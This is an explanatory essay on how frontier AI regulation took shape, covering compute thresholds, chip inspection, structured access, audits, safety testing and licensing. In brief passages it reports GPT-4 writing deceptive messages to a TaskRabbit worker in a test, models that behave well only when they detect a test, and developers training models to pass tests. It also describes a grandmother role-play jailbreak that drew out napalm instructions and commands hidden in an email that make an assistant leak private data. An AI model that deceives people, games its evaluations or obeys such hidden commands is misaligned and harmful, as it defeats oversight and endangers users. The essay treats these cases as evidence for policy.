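1. Governments record each high-end chip as it leaves the factory and keep a directory of owners, which they update when someone resells or destroys a chip. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips.
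2. Built-in software on each chip pauses it at random moments and takes a snapshot of the parameters then in its memory. The owner stores the snapshot, and the chip keeps a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that snapshot. If the timing were predictable, a cheat could swap in false parameters just beforehand.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model.
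4. Inspectors pick chips from the directory at random. They check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
5. The owner produces the transcript that is supposed to explain each snapshot. Inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training and see whether they get nearly the same parameters. They do this on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, so the owner's data stay secret.
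6. Once they accept the transcript as genuine, the inspectors check whether the run broke a rule, for instance by using too much compute or a forbidden kind of data.

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If one randomly chosen chip has a probability q of exposing the forbidden run, then s chips will expose it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^s. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s exceeds the legal limit on a training run by 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. Only the excess counts, because a snapshot taken before the run crosses the limit is not evidence of a violation. Spread over a year, the excess would occupy about 4,000 chips, or 4 per cent of the company's stock. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those involved will have taken at least one within a month. This makes q about 3.8 per cent, so inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90 per cent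 chance of catching the company.

Smaller runs are much harder to catch. A run the size of GPT-3's would need only ten H100s for a year, and finding it among 100,000 would take about 24,000 inspections. Assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit also estimated that detecting a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within a month would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

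These numbers depend on all the technical parts working, and Shavit presented the scheme as a design with open problems. The hardest problem is step 5, because the owner might invent a false transcript that leads to the same snapshot. Researchers had already fooled an earlier, easier version of this test. Companies also owned hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and many chips do other work, such as climate modelling, that inspectors could not easily tell apart from AI training. The scheme also would not stop anyone from copying a model once an illegal run had produced it.

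National rules for a few large companies need much less than Shavit's scheme. A regulator that can demand records and punish false reports may not need to inspect chips. The scheme matters more for an agreement between rival states, the problem that most concerned Dafoe in 2018.

### Does more compute mean more danger?

Measuring compute helps a regulator only if the amount used to train a model is related to how dangerous the model is. Heim and Koessler, who both worked at GovAI, described this relationship as three correlations. Models trained with more compute tend to make smaller errors when predicting text, models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and will rely on them more. None of these correlations is perfect, since some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models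 grow, and risk also depends on who wants to cause harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler concluded that compute was "only a very crude proxy for risk".

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote both the 2020 report and the July 2023 paper, thought computing power was too crude a measure to use in the way governments were using it. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She headed the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her essay into advice for policymakers.

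Part of Hooker's case was that small models were catching up with large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from 39 to 77 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Llama 3 8B has less than 5 per cent as many parameters as GPT-3, but Meta trained it on 50 times as many tokens, so its training took more than twice the compute. Hooker's better example was Falcon 180B, which Llama 3 8B easily outperformed with about a fifth of the training compute.

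She also argued that developers can greatly improve a model after the main training run by letting it reason in steps, giving it tools or having it search for information. She cited an estimate that some of these methods improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the original training compute would. Safety training, by contrast, can make a model much less dangerous without changing which side of the threshold it falls on.

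The rules did not explain how to count operations for a model that sends each token to only some of its parameters, or for a product that combines several models. The US order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, but a developer might avoid it by keeping biological data just under half of the total. One biological model had already exceeded that threshold by a factor of six without clearly posing a new danger. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26.

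Hooker recommended a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year, and an index combining several measures of risk. A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But it would select models by their rank among that year's releases, so if most new models became dangerous, it would still miss most of them.

Heim and Koessler replied in a revised version of their paper that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds were for. They wanted compute to serve as an "initial filter". A company whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would decide which precautions it had to take. European law similarly requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, without automatically treating them as harmful. Capability tests are a better guide to danger,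 but a regulator cannot run them before a model exists, whereas a company can estimate compute before training starts. The threshold also spares small firms, since a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in computing alone by Heim and Koessler's estimate.

This answers much of Hooker's criticism, because a filter can still be useful if it catches some harmless models. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody would be required to test. Heim and Koessler accepted that such models might exist and left them partly to other laws. How much this matters depends on how capable a model below the threshold can become.

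### Reasoning time, distillation and efficiency

Since 2024 developers have found more ways to get strong performance from modest training runs, such as letting a model work longer on each question. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had worked at FHI, warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra compute at the time of use could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. An older model, however, may gain little from 100,000 times more compute per question. Counting compute at the time of use towards the threshold would not solve the problem, because the same model could then be below the threshold for a student and above it for a government. Ord suggested keeping 10^26 FLOP for the main training run and adding a lower threshold for some other systems. Legislators had not taken up this approach by September 2026, when *Beyond Training* compared existing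 regimes and found none that attached a duty to compute at the time of use.

Reasoning models also weaken the case for Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run. One of their reasons was that later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and at most 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. Developers now use far more computing power to teach models to reason. The European Union's guidance also counts later training and the production of artificial training data, so it suits reasoning models better.

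Distillation creates another gap. A developer uses a large model to produce training material for a small one, which can then perform nearly as well at a fraction of the cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to stay below a threshold, along with adapting an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. Distillation still requires a powerful model to learn from, so a threshold may cover the first company to reach a dangerous capability but not those that copy it.

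General progress in algorithms affects every threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 5 × 10^24 by the end of 2026, half the European threshold. The estimate's margin of error ranges from a sixfold to a 250-fold reduction over those three years, and *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold for a single year.

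Small developers may benefit less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the gains came from a few changes, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models. It also found that these changes help more as models get larger. In training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold at the frontier. But runs of that size are billions of times smaller than the ones governments worry about, so the finding gives little reason to expect small gains for a developer just below a threshold.

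Compute thresholds still identify the companies at the frontier. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so the leading developers continue to cross any fixed threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends thresholds on the ground that no other measure is available as early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts these advantages but advises against using compute alone, partly because compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model. The newer evidence mainly undermines the assumption that a model below the threshold is safe enough to ignore.

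Better algorithms also make it hard to decide where to set the threshold. They are a reason to lower it, but even a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would leave the choice to a panel of experts who meet regularly, but experts disagree widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared proposals for international agreements and found four that would ban all training above a set amount of compute. Their limits ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

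Inspection becomes harder for the same reason. In Shavit's scheme, the number of inspections rises as the forbidden training run gets smaller. If a dangerous model came to need only a twentieth as much compute, and the world's stock of chips stayed the same, the scheme would need more than 4,600 inspectors instead of 232. According to *The Closing Window*, governing AI through compute would probably no longer be feasible if one consumer graphics chip became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

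## Testing, restricted access and licensing before July 2023

A regulator can use a compute threshold to pick out the models worth examining. It then has to decide how to examine them, who may use them, and whether their developers need permission to go ahead. Researchers in and around the Oxford group had written about testing and access for several years before the July paper, but much less about licences.

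### Structured access

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and let approved customers use it over the internet. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this kind of arrangement and set out a theory of it. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself.

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, started from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Anyone with the parameter file can copy it and, with suitable hardware, run it. Developers who worried about misuse had mostly tried to withhold some of the information. Shevlane thought this was bound to work badly, because no amount of information lets a user do only harmless things. For example, researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text,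 because its replies were often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Developers also cannot take information back after sharing it.

A company that keeps the model on its own servers can vet customers, ban some uses, watch for abuse and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. OpenAI allowed customers to extract keywords from a text with GPT-3, forbade spam, and judged social media posts case by case. The company also has to stop users from escaping these limits by retraining the model or building a copy. A customer could build a copy by training a new model on the old one's answers, the same distillation that weakens compute thresholds, so the company can cap how many questions each customer asks.

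Some models have to run on the user's own machine, such as those in self-driving cars, which cannot count on an internet connection. Researchers had devised defences for these models, including extra parameters that ruin a model's performance if anyone alters it. But the developer cannot see what the user is doing, and Shevlane called this version of structured access "an uphill struggle".

One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane answered that governments could regulate access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or that an independent body could host many developers' models and decide who may use them. He also doubted that publishing a model spreads power, because each user becomes free to run it but gains no say over how others do. As a crude comparison, making handcuffs widely available would mostly help the police,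 who have the legal right to use them. This is a fair reply to the claim that openness makes people equal, but it doesn't show that a company will make good decisions about access. Shevlane relied on public rules for that, and they barely existed in 2022.

Oxford can reasonably claim credit for the theory of restricted access, since Shevlane worked there and thanked Bostrom, Dafoe, Garfinkel and Anderljung for their comments. Companies developed the practice, and OpenAI had commercial reasons for it as well as worries about disinformation.

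### Outside audits and government monitoring

Restricted access still leaves the public relying on the company's word that its model is safe. Brundage and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020, in the same report that called for better measurement of compute. They pointed out that air passengers' trust in a manufacturer comes from the laws and institutions behind airline safety and has little to do with the manufacturer's advertising.

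Their main institutional proposal was the third-party audit. An independent auditor would see confidential information under secure conditions and report whether the company's claims about safety, privacy or fairness were accurate. They thought that auditing in general might take at least four forms:

- an independent body with government backing and the power to impose sanctions
- several government agencies working together
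- private expert organisations
- a company that audits itself and publishes some of the results

The report did not choose between these. Nobody had yet established good methods for auditing AI, and it was unclear who would pay. One option was a "regulatory market", in which private regulators compete to meet goals that the government sets. The report formally recommended only that a task force study how to conduct and fund audits. It also raised the possibility of licensing auditors.

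Brundage and colleagues also recommended red teaming, in which people try to break or misuse a system to find its weaknesses. They wanted companies to pay outsiders who discover flaws and to share information about accidents. These practices were already common in computer security or aviation, so the report's main contribution was to gather them and apply them to AI.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should do some of the checking themselves. Whittlestone was then at Cambridge and Clark at Anthropic, but both had written with members of the Oxford group.

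Whittlestone and Clark complained that governments learned about AI mainly by consulting experts occasionally, which was too slow. They preferred the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which in 2019 evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their accuracy varied considerably between demographic groups. They wanted governments to run such tests continuously. Officials would also follow scores on standard benchmarks and estimate the compute behind new results, to anticipate new abilities before companies sold them. Without such monitoring, they predicted, new products would surprise politicians and lead to hurried, ill-informed laws, while industry paid for measurements that suited its own interests.

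The July 2023 paper cites this work, but the two differ on how much a government should be able to see. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to examine products already on the market, with only an ordinary customer's access. They presented monitoring partly as a way to intervene earlier and less heavily than through regulation. The 2023 agenda would have required companies to disclose information about models not yet on sale. *The Closing Window* later also recommended compulsory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and warned that benchmarks often fail to capture the capabilities that matter.

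### How test results were supposed to govern a model

By May 2023 Shevlane had moved to Google DeepMind and was first author of the most detailed plan for using safety tests, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper had 21 authors. Ten worked at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, and two, Garfinkel and Anderljung, worked at GovAI. Seven also co-wrote the July paper.

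"Model evaluation for extreme risks" dealt with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, deceiving people, helping to build weapons and spreading copies of the model. It also proposed alignment evaluations to establish whether a model was inclined to cause harm, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody had given it. Its rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that a malicious user controlled it or that the model itself had harmful goals.

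The tests would then feed into decisions throughout the model's life:

1. Before a large training run, the developer tests earlier and smaller models for warning signs, forecasts how the new model will behave and assesses the risk of training it.
2. During training, the developer repeats the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying, it can pause the run, look for the cause, change the data or methods, or settle for a weaker model.
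3. Before release, the developer's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors all test the model. The developer uses the results to decide whether release is safe and which safeguards it needs. A regulator could set a minimum period for this.
4. The developer releases the model in stages, and gives more people access as evidence of its safety builds up.
5. After release, the developer watches how people use the model, tests it again after any update that could add to the risk, and restricts or withdraws it if new dangers appear.

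Throughout, the developer would report important results to outsiders and protect the model from theft. It might have to test a model even before using it inside the company, for example to write code.

Most of these decisions belong to the developer, but Shevlane and colleagues suggested that policymakers set up formal reporting, require outside audits of highly capable models, and state clearly in regulation that companies should not release models that pose extreme risks. They added, in a single sentence, that "in mature governance regimes" a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator, which would in effect be a licence to train.

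Some of the testing had already begun. The evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether they could acquire resources and copy themselves. In one test, the team used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 could help with cyberattacks and buy certain chemicals.

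A bad result on such a test is much more informative than a good one, because a model that fails to help a tester plan an attack might still do so if asked differently. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better on some problems when it reasoned step by step. Shevlane and colleagues listed other reasons a test might mislead. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on small ones may miss them. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while being tested. A company might train its model to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Publishing the tests could also help someone build a dangerous model, by showing what to train it on. They therefore called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

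They said that "sufficiently concerning" results should delay or stop a training run, but they also didn't set a threshold. This omission matters more for regulation than for research, because until someone sets a threshold in advance, a company under commercial pressure can run every test on the list and still decide that the results are acceptable.

### The GovAI survey of experts

GovAI had meanwhile asked experts what AI companies should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) focused on "AGI labs", companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The term also covered Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research.

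To choose whom to survey, the seven authors, all at GovAI, picked sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and added some individuals from elsewhere. They invited 92 people, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half the respondents worked at AGI labs. They rated up to 50 statements about what the labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

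On average, the respondents agreed with every statement. The share who agreed somewhat or strongly reached 98 per cent (50 of 51 people) for each of pre-release risk assessments, third-party audits, dangerous-capability evaluations and red teaming by outsiders.

Respondents were less enthusiastic about involving governments. The average score was 1.9 for risk assessment before release, but 1.1 for registering large training runs with a state body and 0.9 for notifying a state body before release. On notification, lab employees averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5, though the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

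The main problem with these numbers is how GovAI chose the 92 people it invited. It used a purposive sample, picking people for their knowledge instead of drawing them at random from a larger group. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew, and had included few people from fields such as aviation safety or the social study of technology. Non-response is a smaller problem, because even if all 41 people who did not reply had opposed third-party audits, 50 of the 92, or 54 per cent, would still have been in favour.

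The 33 respondents who agreed to be named support this. They include Dafoe, Barnhart, Trager, Shevlane and Ord, all of whom had worked at or visited Oxford or GovAI, and two people from Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder. Others were less closely connected, such as the Harvard law professor Noah Feldman and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models. The survey shows that people who already worked on the safety of advanced AI, including many inside the companies, broadly agreed on a list of good practices, but it cannot show what share of AI researchers, or of experts on regulation, held these views.

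Even that agreement is fairly shallow, because the statements were short and general. Two people who support third-party audits may still disagree about who should conduct them, what standard to use and what should happen when a company fails. The "careful management" question in GovAI's 2019 survey of Americans had the same weakness. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording raised agreement, and saw this as an advantage, since others could work out the details later. They also asked only what labs should do, not what the law should require, and none of their 50 statements mentioned a licence.

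### What a licence could cover

People who called for licensing in 2023 often meant different things. A government can license a company or a particular model, and it can require permission to train a model or to release it.

| | Permission to train | Permission to release |
|---|---|---|
| **Licence for the company** | The company must show that it is secure and well run before it starts any large training run | The company must hold a licence before it offers any powerful model to the public |
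| **Licence for the model** | The regulator approves one training run, using the developer's plans and tests of earlier models | The regulator approves one finished model after testing it |

Before training there is no model to test, so a regulator deciding whether to license it has to rely on planned compute, earlier models and the company's precautions. A decision to license release can draw on tests of the model itself, but a release licence does nothing about a model that is stolen first or that the company uses only internally. Licensing companies is less work than licensing models, but a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, and only a check on the model would catch it. Anderljung and colleagues later considered licences for both training and release.

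### Public calls for licences, up to June 2023

The idea of government approval for software was several years old. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt had proposed a federal agency, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, that could require approval for some algorithms before anyone sold or used them. Pollsters were asking the public about something similar by early 2023. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported a regulator with the power to approve certain AI systems in advance, and an April survey that put support at 70 per cent. (They date the January poll to 2022 in their text, but their reference list gives 2023.)

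Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, a non-profit that does research for the US government, made an early call in Congress for licensing the most capable models. On 8 March, before he made that call, he had advised the government only to consider a regulatory framework and tracking where the most powerful computing hardware goes, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023).

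Six weeks later, Matheny (2023) proposed specific reporting thresholds in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written statement for a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. Companies would have to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations (a smaller unit than the FLOP) and models with more than 100 billion parameters. The authority would come from the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The statement did not include a proposal to license models.

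Matheny went further at the hearing on 19 April by calling for a licensing regime, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). In the passage that Anderljung and colleagues quote, he wanted the regime to cover the models that companies were building and the compute they used. He also wanted to stop companies from freely sharing tools above a certain size and capability, and to require guarantees of security before deployment. He was mostly describing permission to release models, and only hinted at permission to train them.

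The other, more drastic option discussed that day was a six-month pause in AI development, which the Future of Life Institute had called for in an open letter. Two other witnesses, from the software companies Palantir and Shift5, told the senators that a pause was impractical. A licence, by contrast, would let development continue under conditions. Senator Joe Manchin asked the witnesses for recommendations that Congress could turn into legislation, "as quickly as possible".

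Altman's testimony on 16 May made licensing much more prominent. He suggested to the Senate Judiciary Committee panel a combination of licensing and testing for both the development and the release of models. According to GeekWire (2023), he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. The law firm Pillsbury counted four senators at the hearing who supported a federal AI agency: the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Supporting an agency did not necessarily mean supporting licences, since an agency might only collect reports.

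On 22 May, OpenAI's leaders posted *Governance of superintelligence*, which suggested an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful AI projects. Microsoft released *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* on 25 May, and Anderljung and colleagues cite it alongside Matheny's remarks on licensing.

By the end of May, six weeks before the July paper, a think tank president, the head of OpenAI and one of the world's largest software companies had all entered the debate on licensing. Some of them had ties to the Oxford group. Matheny answered GovAI's survey within three weeks of his testimony, and Leung and O'Keefe worked for Altman. They may have discussed licences in private well before anyone mentioned them in the Senate. But Oxford's published work contains little that Matheny or Altman could have borrowed for this proposal.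 Structured access left the decision with the developer unless a government stepped in, the 2020 report discussed licences only for auditors, and the sentence about approving training runs appeared in the same month as Altman's testimony. When Anderljung and colleagues introduced the idea in July, they referred readers to Matheny, Microsoft and the Senate hearing, and compared it with the licences governments already require for airlines, power stations, drug manufacturers and banks.

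## The July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation

When Anderljung and colleagues published their paper on 6 July 2023, others had already suggested compute thresholds, dangerous-capability tests, outside audits and licences. The paper's contribution was to fit these measures together and describe when a government should move from the mild ones to the severe ones.

### The authors and their employers

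Four of the 24 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation (Anderljung, Korinek, Trager and Jonas Schuett) and four listed OpenAI (Leung, O'Keefe, Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who also worked at the University of Toronto). Barnhart and Lewis Ho were at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz was at Microsoft, and Hooker was at Cohere For AI. A third of the authors therefore had a post at an AI company. Shavit listed Harvard but did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Two others were at the law firm Akin Gump, and the remaining nine came from universities, think tanks and other non-profits.

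Of the six lead authors, the paper's contribution notes credit only Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe with writing and research. Two of these three worked at OpenAI.

All three had also been at GovAI when it was based at Oxford. Leung and Anderljung had helped run it, and O'Keefe (2020), in *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, mentions an internship there in summer 2018.

Besides Barnhart, a former GovAI visitor, two more authors from outside the group had Oxford connections. Brundage was a research fellow at FHI from 2016 to 2018, and GovAI's 2020 report listed Tantum Collins, then at DeepMind, as an affiliate. At least nine of the 24 authors therefore had a past or present tie to the group, though Collins's was loose. Barnhart, Leung, O'Keefe and Whittlestone still had ties to GovAI in 2026, when its *Team* page listed them as affiliates.

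Being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim, so readers cannot tell which author supported which claim. In a summary for GovAI's website, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that readers might suspect a bias towards the companies, and called this suspicion "healthy". According to GovAI's *Webinar*, Anderljung and O'Keefe also discussed the paper that summer with two outsiders, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai.

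### Three problems with waiting until release

"Frontier AI Regulation" argues for going beyond sector rules because of three problems, which it calls the Unexpected Capabilities Problem, the Deployment Safety Problem and the Proliferation Problem.

Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. As they add data and compute, the model's average error falls smoothly, but a particular skill can improve suddenly. Researchers had seen this with unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and a type of arithmetic. Nobody can test a general model for every possible skill, and users go on finding new ones after release, as they did when they learned to make GPT-3 reason step by step. A model can also gain abilities after the developer has tested it, when a customer fine-tunes it or connects it to a search engine.

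Three other researchers, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, had argued that the sudden jumps were a "mirage" created by the way testers score answers. If a test gives a mark only when every digit of a long sum is right, the score of a model that gets steadily better at each digit will stay close to zero for a long time and then rise sharply.

"Frontier AI Regulation" replied in an appendix that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since people want to know how often a self-driving car crashes. It added that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure to follow. A wrong answer in mathematics might count as nearly right because the number is close, or because the model made a single slip, such as multiplying instead of dividing. The reply is good enough for the paper's purpose, because a regulator wants to know when a model will become able to do something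 harmful, and a smooth curve is little use if experts can identify it only afterwards. Better forecasting could still shrink the problem, and the paper called for governments to pay for research on it.

The Deployment Safety Problem concerns safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. In a later article for Lawfare, Anderljung and Korinek recalled that in April 2023 someone got ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm by asking it to play the user's dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. An attacker can also hide commands in an email that make an AI assistant send the recipient's private data to the attacker when it reads the message. Some harm depends on facts the developer cannot see, such as whether a company or a propagandist is asking for a persuasive text, or whether the person in a photograph agreed to have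 it altered.

Proliferation is the spread of a capability beyond the company that first developed it. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, which meant that many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. "Frontier AI Regulation" gave five examples of how quickly capabilities had spread.

| Original model | What happened next | Time taken |
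|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces | Nvidia published the model, and fake social media accounts were using its pictures later that year | Immediate |
| LLaMa, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers | Users posted its parameters online, against Meta's terms | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an imitation, Alpaca | About 3 months |
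| GPT-3 | DeepMind developed Gopher, which did better on many tests | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | Researchers released a similarly capable model, OpenFold | About 2 years |

They cautioned that these cases might not be typical and that some were harmless or even beneficial. They also noted that Alpaca seems not to have matched the model it imitated. The cases differ, too, in what a regulator could have done about them. Tighter rules on access might have prevented the LLaMa leak, but no restriction on GPT-3 would have stopped Gopher, which came from a rival company's own research.

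The three problems make one another worse. A developer cannot build a safeguard against a dangerous skill it does not know about, and it cannot take the model back once other people have copies. Someone may also steal the model before its public release. *Frontier AI Regulation* concluded that regulation had to begin while the model was still in development.

### From voluntary standards to licences

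Anderljung and colleagues described three building blocks: safety standards, information for regulators, and some way of making developers comply.

Companies, academics, civil society groups and consumer representatives would write the standards together. The standards could begin as voluntary practices, some of which might later become law. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged that nobody yet had a comprehensive set of tests on which to base them, and called on governments to put money and talent into developing one.

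A regulator could get information by inviting companies to disclose it, requiring regular reports, commissioning audits and protecting whistleblowers. American law has required companies to publish similar reports on their finances since 1934. A government office full of details about the most powerful models would attract spies, so *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends that it collect only what it clearly needs and show this to few people.

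"Frontier AI Regulation" sets out options for compliance that increase in strictness. In the least strict, companies regulate themselves, perhaps with certificates from an outside body. The paper says this would help build expertise but would probably not be enough.

At the next level, the law makes the standards compulsory and a supervisory authority punishes companies that break them. It could publish offenders' names, as financial regulators do with insider traders, or impose fines. In the worst cases, it could bar a company from the market. "Frontier AI Regulation" gives the hypothetical example of a developer that repeatedly released models that greatly helped cybercriminals, caused billions of dollars of damage and ignored explicit instructions to stop. To catch such a company, the authority would need the power to demand documents, inspect sites and order audits.

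Fines and bans come after a company has broken the rules. Licensing, the strictest option, would require a company to get the government's approval first. *Frontier AI Regulation* first discussed a licence to release a model widely, which a developer would earn by showing that it had met the safety standards, much as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it. The paper suggested that models capable of large-scale harm might also need a licence for development, because a model could be stolen, used inside the company or tried out on paid testers well before any public release. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it could protect its models from theft, kept a register of safety incidents and assessed the risks before each new training run.

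Governments seldom license research in this way, but "Frontier AI Regulation" cites two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights, and they operate under special restrictions. The Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins to register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. The second comparison is less convincing, since those germs and toxins are listed because scientists already know they are dangerous, whereas a developer would need a licence for a frontier model partly because nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous.

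Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that it could be too burdensome for the models of 2023, and in GovAI's summary they left open whether it was "both warranted and feasible right now". They wanted work on standards and on information for regulators to start at once, but did not ask governments to introduce licences immediately. They also did not specify how much evidence would justify moving up to licences, or who would judge it, which is a serious gap in a plan for acting before the first disaster.

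Six months later, in Lawfare, Anderljung and Korinek went somewhat further. They suggested that for the riskiest systems, a company might have to give the regulator a "safety case", a reasoned argument that its model does not pose unacceptable risks. The burden of proof would then fall on the company, which knows far more about the technology. They also thought the United States would probably need a new federal body, which could be part of the Department of Commerce.

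### What developers would have to do

The proposed standards began with dangerous-capability tests of the kind that Shevlane and colleagues had described in May. Developers would also test how controllable a model was, meaning how reliably it did what its user or developer intended. Testers might check how often the model invented facts, whether it refused harmful requests and whether it could deceive its evaluators. A capability would count as dangerous only if it added significantly to the risk that existed without the model. For example, a chatbot that repeats weapon instructions anyone can already find easily adds little risk.

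*Frontier AI Regulation* called for outside experts to check these assessments. They would need skill, time and enough access to the model to try what a real user might try, because a shallow audit could create false confidence. After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment, perhaps every three months and before any large update. The developer would also have to be able to withdraw the model quickly, which would in practice forbid publishing it openly until it appeared safe enough.

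Another possible standard would prevent large jumps from one model to the next. It might limit a new training run to some multiple of the compute used to train the largest model already known to be safe, with an allowance for better algorithms. If the multiple were three and the largest safe model had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the next could use up to 9 × 10^25.

*Frontier AI Regulation* repeatedly cited GovAI's survey as evidence that experts supported these practices. Two of the paper's authors, Barnhart and Trager, had answered the survey themselves, so its support was not independent.

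### One model at four levels of risk

The assessment would determine whether and how a company could release its model. "Frontier AI Regulation" described four levels of risk, each with a different system as an example. All four examples concern biology, so they can also be read as four possible findings about one imaginary AI assistant.

| Level of risk | What the assistant can do | What the company should do |
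|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Answer primary-school questions about biology, and some secondary-school ones | Release it with no extra restrictions under the frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Read and summarise a large body of research as well as a person, without producing new insights | Keep its parameters from high-risk parties and watch it carefully for a period such as 12 months |
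| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | Help to create vaccines but also, without strong safeguards, predict which variants of a pathogen would escape them | Check customers' identities, restrict fine-tuning, ban some uses and monitor the rest |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably control | Design a pathogen that could cause a pandemic like COVID-19, and order its manufacture | Keep it off the market, guard it against theft and consider deleting it |

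Suppose the tests place the assistant on the second level. The company releases it under close watch and can move it down to the first level if a year passes without clear evidence of severe risk. But suppose a customer connects the assistant to specialist laboratory software in the fifth month, and together they can do what the third level describes. The next quarterly check should reveal this, and the company would then have to vet its customers and block the dangerous uses. If users kept getting past those blocks, the assistant would belong on the fourth level and the company would have to withdraw it.

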